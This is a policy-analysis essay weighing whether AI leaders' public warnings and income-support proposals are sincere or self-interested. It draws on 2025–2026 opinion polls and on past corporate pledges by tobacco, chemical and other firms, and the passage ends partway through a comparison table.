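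OpenAI's proposed gift of shares to the government shows how the insurance could work. The scheme was voluntary, and industry sources expected a stake of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies (Tilo, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, 2026). For a purely selfish owner, giving away 5 per cent is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing 50 per cent by about 10 percentage points. A gift of 1 per cent needs to reduce that chance by only about 2 points.

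AI leaders can give up even less by supporting a basic income, because someone else has to pay for it. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) cites Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work within 30 years. Besiroglu expected AI to create enough wealth to support laid-off workers through a basic income. The magazine called this "an easy way to dismiss worries", since only governments can enact one and trials have usually paid no more than about $1,000 a month.

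If leaders talk about sharing wealth as insurance against public anger, they should do it more when the public is angry and less when the anger passes, and they should prefer voluntary gifts to compulsory taxes. Altman's record doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation. He announced in 2016 that he would help fund a study of basic income, which ran in Illinois and Texas until 2024. In 2016 OpenAI was a small research group without a public chatbot to provoke anger, so insurance can hardly explain where he got the idea. It could explain why he and others pressed such ideas harder in 2026, after an attacker targeted his home in April. If a leader kept campaigning for a binding tax after the political threat faded, that would be strong evidence against the insurance motive.

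### Hiring people who worry

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and some of those researchers are afraid of the technology. A leader who shares their fears, or seems to, can hire people who would refuse to work for a company that dismissed those fears. There is little public evidence of how much this matters, because companies do not publish their recruits' reasons for joining.

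Unlike the other audiences, recruits will soon be able to check whether a leader's statements are sincere. A researcher who joins a company's safety team finds out within months how the company treats it, which a legislator may never learn. An insincere leader can use these statements to recruit people but may struggle to keep them, and those who leave can tell others what they saw. It is therefore harder for an insincere leader to gain a hiring advantage than a headline or a rise in the share price.

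If recruitment is an important motive for these warnings, researchers who care about safety should cluster at the companies whose leaders warn most, and should leave when their company doesn't act on those warnings. If a company cut its safety work and still easily kept or replaced these researchers, that would be evidence against the recruitment motive, because it would show that the leader did not need the warnings to attract staff.

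### What the warnings cost

Most obviously, these statements can frighten customers. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies presented 1,087 US adults with an AI executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and recorded their spoken reactions. The firm classed 48 per cent of the responses as fear or hard opposition. This suggests that the forecast is poor advertising, although Slingshot asked the general public, not the managers who decide whether to buy AI for their companies.

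So far the fear has not stopped people from using the products. The share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 to 36 per cent between August 2025 and May 2026, according to Laughlin. But the share who use chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026.

Public hostility may cost companies more when it stops them from building. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults, nearly all of whom had also answered a few months earlier. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Leaders' warnings are unlikely to be the main cause, because the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise over the same period. It went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

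Warnings also help politicians who want tougher laws, as Warren's use of the industry's own forecasts shows. An insincere leader who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason not to predict mass unemployment. But leaders who expect regulation anyway may gain by speaking early and helping to write it.

Warning publicly about a harm can both increase and reduce a company's legal risk. Someone suing a company for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is easier if its chief executive has described that harm in an essay. But a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, so the same warning can protect it against shareholders who later claim they weren't told.

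Officials may also resent a company that makes their plans look reckless. In the best-known case, the US Department of War blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department was punishing that refusal, not anything Anthropic's leaders had said about the dangers of AI, so the case is little evidence of what leaders risk by giving warnings.

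### Do people believe them?

If AI leaders make these statements to win trust, the results have been poor. Besides Laughlin, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and YouGov's survey for Anthropic (2026) asked Americans how much they trust the companies.

| Survey | Field dates | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | 51,993 | 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used |
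| Laughlin | May 2026 | 1,048 | 12% agree that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy; 13% agree that the companies sincerely want to limit harm |
| Verasight | June 2026 | 1,690 | 9% think the companies' proposed regulations are mainly meant to protect the public, 43% mainly to benefit the companies, 15% both equally; 33% are unsure |

These figures are easy to overstate. Only 28 per cent of Laughlin's respondents agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so the 12 per cent figure does not mean that the other 88 per cent distrust the leaders. Many people have no view, and 73 per cent had no opinion of Anthropic. The answers also depend on the question. Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies less than the federal government to make decisions about AI, while Laughlin's trusted them more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. Someone could hold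 both opinions if they thought the companies used AI competently but judged their own industry poorly.

Trust has been falling while the warnings continue. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the warnings, so the decline does not show that they failed.

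People seem to judge a leader's warning separately from the leader's fitness to deal with the risk. Slingshot quoted Musk's view that AI is a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked participants whether they trusted him to manage such risks. Most did not, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the thing he warned about. Anthropic, by contrast, drew praise from supporters of both parties for refusing the military uses. The question mentioned surveillance of Americans, which may partly explain the praise.

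A pause in development might also do more for trust than another warning. In August 2026 the non-profit Just Capital polled 1,000 adults online, without random sampling, about pausing or slowing AI so that testers could evaluate each model more carefully. In its *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 72 per cent supported this and 51 per cent said it would raise their trust in AI companies, though only 18 per cent said it would raise it a lot. People are also not always good at predicting their own reactions.

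Public ownership is more popular than the companies' credibility would suggest. Verasight polled people on a bill to transfer 50 per cent of AI companies' stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69 per cent among the half of the sample told that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64 per cent among the half told that the senator was Sanders, a gap that may be due to chance. According to Verasight's summary, 48 per cent of Republicans supported the bill even with his name on it. The question did not mention drawbacks, such as possible losses for pension funds that own the shares, so support might shrink in a real campaign. Even so, this support gives AI leaders a selfish reason to offer a smaller stake before Congress considers a larger one.

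### When belief and interest agree

Self-interest and sincerity are likely to occur together among the founders of AI companies, though observers often treat them as alternatives. Someone who expects AI to transform the world will tend to think it both dangerous and profitable, and is also more likely than most to start an AI company. Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and great companies is what one would expect from such a founder. Evidence that he wants to make money therefore does little to show that he is not worried.

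Self-interest can also shape belief. A leader whose fortune depends on building AI may come to sincerely believe that the world is safest if his own company builds it first. An observer who confirmed his sincerity would still know very little about whether he would keep a promise when it hurt him, because this belief never requires him to give anything up.

Different motives usually lead leaders to the same routine decisions, such as whether to test a model before release. Motives matter more when the test results are bad. Suppose that a week before a share sale, tests show that the new model could help an amateur make a weapon, and only a few employees know. Customers and officials will not reward the company for a delay they cannot see the reason for, and investors will punish it. A leader who fears the weapon more than the lost money will delay the release anyway.

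Even a decision to release would not show whether the leader's safety statements were sincere. He might believe, perhaps correctly, that a careless rival will release something worse within days. The decision would be more informative if he had promised beforehand that the company would delay in this situation whatever its rivals did, because he could not then use the rival as an excuse without breaking his word.

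## Did other industries keep the promises their leaders made?

Most AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to know whether the companies will keep them. Companies in other industries made comparable promises decades ago, and courts and academics have since checked some of them. In each of the five cases below, the companies made their promises while critics were pressing them, so their leaders had a selfish reason to make them whether or not they were sincere.

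### The cigarette makers' research pledge

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. Experiments on mice had recently suggested that cigarettes might cause cancer. The companies replied that this was unproven, and said they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They pledged to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to set up a research committee under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", with advisers who had no stake in the cigarette business. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a page in an archive of industry documents, reproduces the text.

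The companies founded the committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and funded it until the 1990s. Their spending alone doesn't show that they kept their word, because they picked the original advisers and chose nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. The chairman of the advisers, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had run no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists who held the council's grants, only one in six said that their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

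Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, had already reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and written that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. But a lawyer for the industry said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the charge to prove false, so the people who signed the Frank Statement could have meant at least part of it. This is much harder to believe of their successors, who were still telling Congress in 1994 that nobody had proved smoking causes cancer.

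In 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling something harmful. Another vice-president repeated the promise in 1972. But Philip Morris itself would judge whether cigarettes were harmful, so it could avoid breaking the promise by never concluding that they were.

The penalty came very late. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a legal settlement dissolved the research council in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009, finding that they had made false statements "with intent to deceive", according to Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) in *Compromise or Capitulation?*. Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections. According to *Exposure to Court-Ordered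 Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, these first appeared on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement. An executive who signed the statement had little reason to fear a punishment that the company would face long after he had retired.

The industry spent millions of dollars on the research council, but this sunk cost didn't reveal its motives. A company would have paid for research whether it wanted to learn the truth or to tell smokers that scientists were still looking for it.

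### Philip Morris's support for regulation

Philip Morris later broke with its rivals and spent years campaigning for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates food and medicines, to regulate cigarettes too. The Senate first passed a version of a bill to allow this in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), and Congress enacted the law in June 2009. Philip Morris had said that it wanted regulation and it did back the bill, but its reasons still need explaining.

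The company's papers, which became public after the 1998 settlement, help explain its campaign for regulation. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* traces the campaign to the company's bad reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company's market research found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF (2005), the University of California campus where the study took place.

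Competitors saw a simpler motive, and some called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand (Oneindia, 2007). By late 2008 Philip Morris sold 50.4 per cent of American cigarettes, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. When a law limits advertising, smaller brands lose their main way of winning smokers from the leader. The law also exempted products on the market by 15 February 2007 from FDA approval, which most later products would need. Glantz and colleagues argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because any regulation tends to preserve the existing order, with Philip Morris at the top.

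The law was still a gain for public health. It allowed the FDA to order cuts in harmful ingredients, banned many flavourings, restricted marketing to young people and required graphic warnings. But it also barred the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, and it exempted menthol from the flavour ban. Health groups had negotiated these terms with Philip Morris. Glantz and colleagues opposed the deal and wrote only weeks after it passed, so their warnings about its effects were predictions. Cigarette companies sued over the graphic warnings, a court struck them down in 2012, and the companies' litigation was still delaying a new set ten years later, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

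Years of support for a bill are good evidence that a company wants it. But a market leader with no interest in smokers' health would have backed the same law as Philip Morris, so the company's support was poor evidence that it had come to care more about smokers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety and emergencies. They required members to keep reducing waste but set no numerical target. Companies graded their own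 progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive.

The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the main study it had never done so for that reason. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The US government already required large factories to report their toxic chemical emissions, so outsiders could check whether Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, and the rest were the comparison group.

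King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year they estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that. This kept companies from scoring badly merely because they were large or in a dirty line of business.

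When the programme began, members polluted more than non-members of the same size in the same business. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, though this result was less certain than the others. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

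Non-members of Responsible Care cut their pollution at least as fast as members did. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group the programme would have looked like a success. A member could truthfully have told the public that it had joined and then cut its pollution.

King and Lenox thought that some companies used Responsible Care as a "smoke screen". Before 1989, each company responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once the members had all signed the same codes, it was harder to tell a careless company from a careful one, an effect that signalling theory calls pooling. Dirtier companies had more to gain from this, since they were more likely to face lawsuits and protests and could point to their membership in reply.

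### The Business Roundtable's statement on stakeholders

From 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, officially held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. On 19 August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement declaring "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", including customers, employees, suppliers and communities. Large investment firms had been pressing companies to show that they contributed to society. In 2018 the head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had warned chief executives that they could lose the firm's support if they did not.

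For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signatories whether their boards had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that disclosed this, 47 said that the chief executive had signed without board approval. Boards normally vote on major changes, so the simplest explanation is that the chief executives did not think they were making a major change. Only about 30% of the signatories replied, but the professors wrote in The Wall Street Journal (2020) that they saw no reason to think companies with board approval would have been less willing to say so.

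This method can be useful for any company promise because an observer does not have to wait to see whether the company keeps it. The observer can ask who had to approve the promise and whether anyone's budget or job changed as a result. A sincere chief executive might still sign a statement without the board's approval if it described what the company already did, but then signing did not commit the company to anything new.

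The signatories' conduct does not support that kinder reading. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared 141 of the original signatories with other public companies, weighted to match them in size and industry. They used a database of federal penalties above $5,000 to identify violations. Signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no better and sometimes worse, and they spent more on lobbying. These gaps did not shrink after the companies signed. The follow-up covered only 2020 and 2021, so it would have missed slower improvements, and the pandemic disrupted almost every company in those years.

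Raghunandan and Rajgopal also looked at 59 companies that signed later, after seeing how the public had reacted. The early signatories had worse records than their peers, while the late signatories' records were no different from those of companies that never signed. The late group was small, so that comparison is weak. Under the usual theory of costly signals, the early signatories should have had the better records, because signing first was riskier.

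Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that signing constrained chief executives, because a signatory who then mistreated employees would be publicly shamed. They found that signatories had higher environmental and social scores from the data company Refinitiv, and that signing predicted further gains in the scores for treatment of employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

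Like Dammann and Lawrence, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that rating agencies ranked signatories above their peers, but they cite research showing that such scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses about itself, not its violations or emissions. If that is right, Dammann and Lawrence's main finding shows that companies that make public statements about their values also publish more reports about them. The withdrawals from Russia are better evidence because they are acts, but the effect was small, and the 2019 statement had nothing to do with Russia. Penalties are an imperfect measure because they depend partly on where inspectors look, but they are harder than scores for a company's communications department to influence.

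Both studies examine whether signing distinguishes companies that treat people well from those that do not, and the penalty records suggest that it does not. Neither study shows that the chief executives were lying.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known example of a company that eventually kept its promise. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. On 30 June 1975 DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". A hostile case study, *Du Pont*, sets this beside a trade magazine's report from that summer that the company's chairman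 had called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

DuPont's promise had the same form as Philip Morris's promise to stop selling cigarettes if they proved harmful, and for ten years DuPont behaved much as Philip Morris did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont funded research, asked Congress to wait for the results, and warned of job losses. After the United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978 and regulators proposed going further, DuPont helped organize an industry alliance to oppose further regulation. It also stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

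In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that, if CFC production kept growing, it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production.

DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs altogether. On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged it to honour its pledge from the 1970s. The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by the pledge but that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Later that month a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned and that CFCs were probably responsible. Within about a week, DuPont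 announced that it would end production, but gave no date.

DuPont said that it had followed the science, and the timing supports this. One of its managers testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had in effect decided two years earlier, when it had strong commercial reasons. Its CFC business had not been very profitable since the spray-can ban left the industry with too many factories. DuPont expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price of CFCs, with few competitors able to make them. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Both accounts can be true, because the scientists' report may have determined when DuPont stopped, after the expected profits had made it willing to stop.

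Law made the promise easier to keep. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage from it. AI leaders cite the same worry about competitors when they call for shared rules instead of acting alone. Later agreements and American law set deadlines that DuPont had left out of its announcement. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. Compliance was also fairly easy to check, because fewer than half a dozen major companies made most of the world's CFCs and the industry already had a reliable system for reporting production.

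DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed some of the profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and restricted several substitutes, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying DuPont's new chemicals. If DuPont had foreseen all this, it might have fought harder in 1986.

Outsiders would have learned little about DuPont's character from its 1975 pledge, because a chairman who cared only about profit would probably also have ended production in 1988. The pledge was of some use because it gave the senators something to quote, but DuPont refused them until new evidence arrived.

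### Penalties, monitoring and profit

The cases suggest that monitoring is not enough without a penalty. Responsible Care's members operated in one of the most closely measured industries in America, yet they did not improve faster than other companies. King and Lenox contrast them with the owners of American nuclear power plants, who run a self-regulating body called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Twice the institute gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and weaker competition, so the threat of a shutdown cannot fully explain that success.

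Penalties need someone outside the industry who can see what companies are doing. The cigarette companies faced severe penalties in principle, but for decades the evidence stayed in their own files. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and an outside threat from government or campaigners. The chemical association moved in this direction after his study, and by 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Embarrassing findings can therefore lead an industry to strengthen a promise, although in this case the public had waited more than ten years.

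Profit was the strongest influence on whether companies kept their promises. DuPont and Philip Morris both acted on their words when doing so suited their business, but honest research threatened the cigarette makers' main product. This makes it hard to judge leaders by their company's record. If a law makes a promise profitable to keep, the company will probably keep it and the public will get what it wanted, but observers will learn little about what the company would do when keeping a promise is expensive. A legislator may not need to know that, as long as the law stays in place.

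Five cases cannot show how often companies keep their promises. Tobacco is famous partly because lawsuits made millions of pages of internal documents public, which rarely happens to other industries. Companies that quietly keep their promises attract little reporting and few lawsuits, so notorious failures are over-represented in any list like this one. Some successes are memorable too, which is why DuPont is included. Many vague promises probably failed without anyone noticing.

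The studies of Responsible Care and the Business Roundtable have less of this problem, because they followed the signatories as a group, including those that behaved well, and compared them with companies that had not signed. Academics may still have chosen these two programmes because they were prominent and looked doubtful. These studies are a better starting point than the tobacco industry's history for judging an AI company that has just signed a voluntary code. They suggest that signing a code with no outside checks or penalties should hardly change an observer's estimate of how the company will behave, but not that the company is lying.

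## What income support have AI leaders proposed, and who would pay?

An AI company leader's proposal for income support gives legislators something to hold him to if it specifies who would pay, at what rate, and what would have to happen before payments began. Such a proposal can also cost him money if his own company is among the payers. As far as the public record shows, none of the four leaders has backed an income bill in Congress. Altman published the most exact proposal, also one of the oldest, in 2021, when OpenAI was a much smaller company.

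### The trial that Altman helped to fund

The basic income study that Altman promised in 2016 began making payments in late 2020. OpenResearch, the non-profit that ran it, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years to spend as they liked. It gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, and randomly chose who was in each group. Altman put in $14 million, according to Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). The monthly payments alone came to nearly $40 million, so other donors must have covered most of the cost.

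The economists who ran the trial, led by Eva Vivalt, published their first results on work in 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. Across the whole group, the economists found no significant increase in education or training and no improvement in job quality, though Yahoo Finance describes some recipients who went back to school or took a temporary pay cut for a job with better prospects.

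Supporters and opponents of basic income can both cite these moderate effects. The trial could not show what a permanent payment to everyone would do, or how people would use the money if AI had taken the jobs they might otherwise have looked for. It also did not address who should pay, because donors funded it.

The basic income trial is still the clearest case of an AI leader spending money to test a policy he favoured. Altman committed to it years before ChatGPT existed, and the results could have embarrassed him. If he had only wanted to look generous, he could have done so more cheaply and with less risk. But a wealthy investor could afford $14 million, so the gift is better evidence that he was curious about basic income than that he would accept a heavy tax to fund it.

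### Altman's tax, and his "slice" of compute

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a national fund that would collect 2.5 per cent of large companies' market value each year, in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of privately held land, in dollars. The fund would pay every adult a yearly sum in cash and shares, which he estimated could reach about $13,500 within ten years, slightly more than the $12,000 a year that the trial paid. The proposal cost him nothing, since no legislature was considering it. The tax would now take far more from OpenAI than when he proposed it, about $21 billion in shares in a single year at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

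Altman later suggested "universal basic compute", in which people could receive computing power instead of money. On the *All-In* podcast, he imagined everyone getting "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to researchers, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. GPT-7 would be a future OpenAI model. Altman did not say who would pay for the compute.

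That omission matters because the payer determines whether the plan would cost OpenAI money or earn it some. If OpenAI gave the slices away, it would have to pay to run the chips. If the government bought them, it would become one of OpenAI's largest customers, at taxpayers' expense. Recipients would face a risk that cash does not carry, because they could not pay rent with computing power and its resale price could collapse if everyone had a slice to sell. The newsletter writer Weeks warned in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that such schemes could replace citizenship with "corporate dependency".

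On 30 April 2026 Altman told the chief executive of *The Atlantic* that he no longer believed in universal basic income "as much as I once did". According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he thought fixed payments could still be useful but wanted people to share in the gains as AI shifted income from workers to owners. He now preferred collective ownership of compute, company shares or something else.

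Altman may have honestly changed his mind, and there is a reasonable argument for preferring shares to fixed payments, since shares gain value as profits rise. A sceptic could see self-interest in his proposal to give people compute, because OpenAI sells it. But giving out shares dilutes the existing owners' stakes, so a purely selfish Altman would probably have proposed only compute. The change was also smaller than the headlines suggested, because the fund he proposed in 2021 would already have paid people partly in shares.

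### OpenAI's policy paper and its critics

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas. According to *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it proposed shifting taxes from wages to corporate income and capital gains, and taxing automated labour. The reasoning is that wage taxes fund much of the American safety net, so revenue would fall just as more people needed help. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund, started with help from AI companies, that would pay its returns to citizens, and benefits that would expand automatically once job losses from AI reached preset levels. It gave no rate for the corporate tax.

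One of OpenAI's proposals would plainly help it sell its product. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company wanted governments to treat access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity. A government that agreed would have reason to pay for people's access. OpenAI announced the paper in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), where it also offered researchers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own models.

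Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover ...". He argued that grand ideas about society make a company look responsible while it builds at full speed. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) connected the paper to the pressures of the company's coming share sale.

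OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and policies usually start as ideas before anyone drafts a bill. The company invited criticism and received more than 400 responses. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argued that readers should take OpenAI's paper seriously despite the company's self-interest, because public institutions had produced nothing as comprehensive. Vincent, who writes about people's bargaining power over AI, thought many of the ideas were quite good.

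These replies defend the ideas, while Leicht questioned the motive, so both sides could be right. The paper is poor evidence about the motive, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both have published it. The missing tax rate is slightly better evidence, because Altman named one in 2021, when OpenAI had much less to lose.

### Musk's federal cheques

Musk wants the federal government to send people cheques large enough to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME". Axios reports that he has argued this would not cause inflation because robots will drive so much growth. Prices rise when people have more money for the same quantity of goods, so they need not rise if robots produce far more goods. But this argument holds only once robots are producing those extra goods, and Musk was already calling for payments in April 2026. He named no amount, no tax and no level of unemployment at which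 the cheques would start.

The plan would cost Musk little. If the Treasury borrowed the money, future taxpayers would owe it, and if the government created the money, nobody would be charged for it directly. Recipients would also have more to spend on what his companies make. BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income, quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who hopes AI leaders will realize how much they need customers with money. That need is a good selfish reason to favour cheques from the Treasury, but a weak reason to favour a tax on one's own company, which would pay the whole tax and get back only a small part of the extra spending.

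Musk has also said that there will be no poverty in the future "and so no need to save ...". Anyone who took this as advice would bear the cost if he were wrong.

### Amodei's taxes and Anthropic's thresholds

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urged a progressive tax. In his June essay, he proposed income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He wrote that a company tax or a capital gains tax might pay for it, but gave no rate for either. Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the June essay and tied its recommendations to the US unemployment rate, which was then 4.3 per cent (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*).

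| Unemployment | What Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|
| About 5 per cent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers who retain staff |
| About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, rules on how fast companies replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | New taxes and new ways to share wealth, possibly including a basic income, but no specific policy yet |

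Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst case. It listed possible policies, such as a higher capital gains tax and a levy on AI use, and said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share". It did not say which unemployment peak it meant as the threshold for that case. American unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and, by most estimates, about 25 per cent in 1933. Gizmodo called the framework "a concept of a plan" in the web address of its sceptical report.

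A distant threshold is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since few people would want a basic income at 4.3 per cent unemployment. Anthropic also cited evidence against its own ideas, noting that wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people forced into worse jobs, had worked well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany. A stronger commitment would be immediate support for a law that would automatically impose a levy if unemployment reached a stated level. A supporter who expects mass job losses, as Amodei says he might, would expect to pay much more under that law than one who privately does not.

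Anthropic would owe a tax on revenue even in years when it lost money, unlike a tax on profits. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at nearly $47 billion in May, so a 1 per cent levy would have cost it about $470 million a year. A higher capital gains tax would fall on Amodei himself, costing him up to $190 million for each extra percentage point if he sold his $19 billion stake, but nothing on shares he gave to charity.

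The recommendation for a scenario of 10 per cent unemployment may be the most costly for Anthropic, because rules that slowed the replacement of workers would reduce sales of Claude. Anthropic insisted that such rules apply to every company, since a company that slowed down alone would lose its market. The investment accounts could instead benefit Anthropic. It wanted them to be able to hold shares in AI companies, and it had filed to sell its own shares nine days earlier. If the companies donated the shares, the plan would cost them money, but if the accounts bought the shares, demand for Anthropic's stock would rise.

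Hassabis has proposed much less. He has said abundance works only if it is "distributed fairly", which he called "more of a political question", according to Quartz. He named no payer or rate, so observers have nothing to check. He may be being modest about his role, since Google's shareholders would bear the cost.

### The response to Sanders's plan

In June 2026 Senator Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). The shares would go into a fund that would pay dividends to the public and spend money on health care, education and housing. The government would also gain votes and seats on the companies' boards.

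Newsday reported that Sanders expected a fund of nearly $7 trillion, which implies companies worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were valued at only about $3 trillion combined in the first half of 2026, so the estimate must cover much larger companies too, presumably including Google's parent.

Altman asked to meet Sanders. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that Altman wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support a 50 per cent public stake. Sanders's spokesman said Altman made no commitment on the senator's main points, which included the AI industry's election spending.

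Altman's own plans make a useful comparison. At a constant valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would give up the following.

| Plan | Share of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2021 tax | 2.5 per cent every year | About $21 billion a year |
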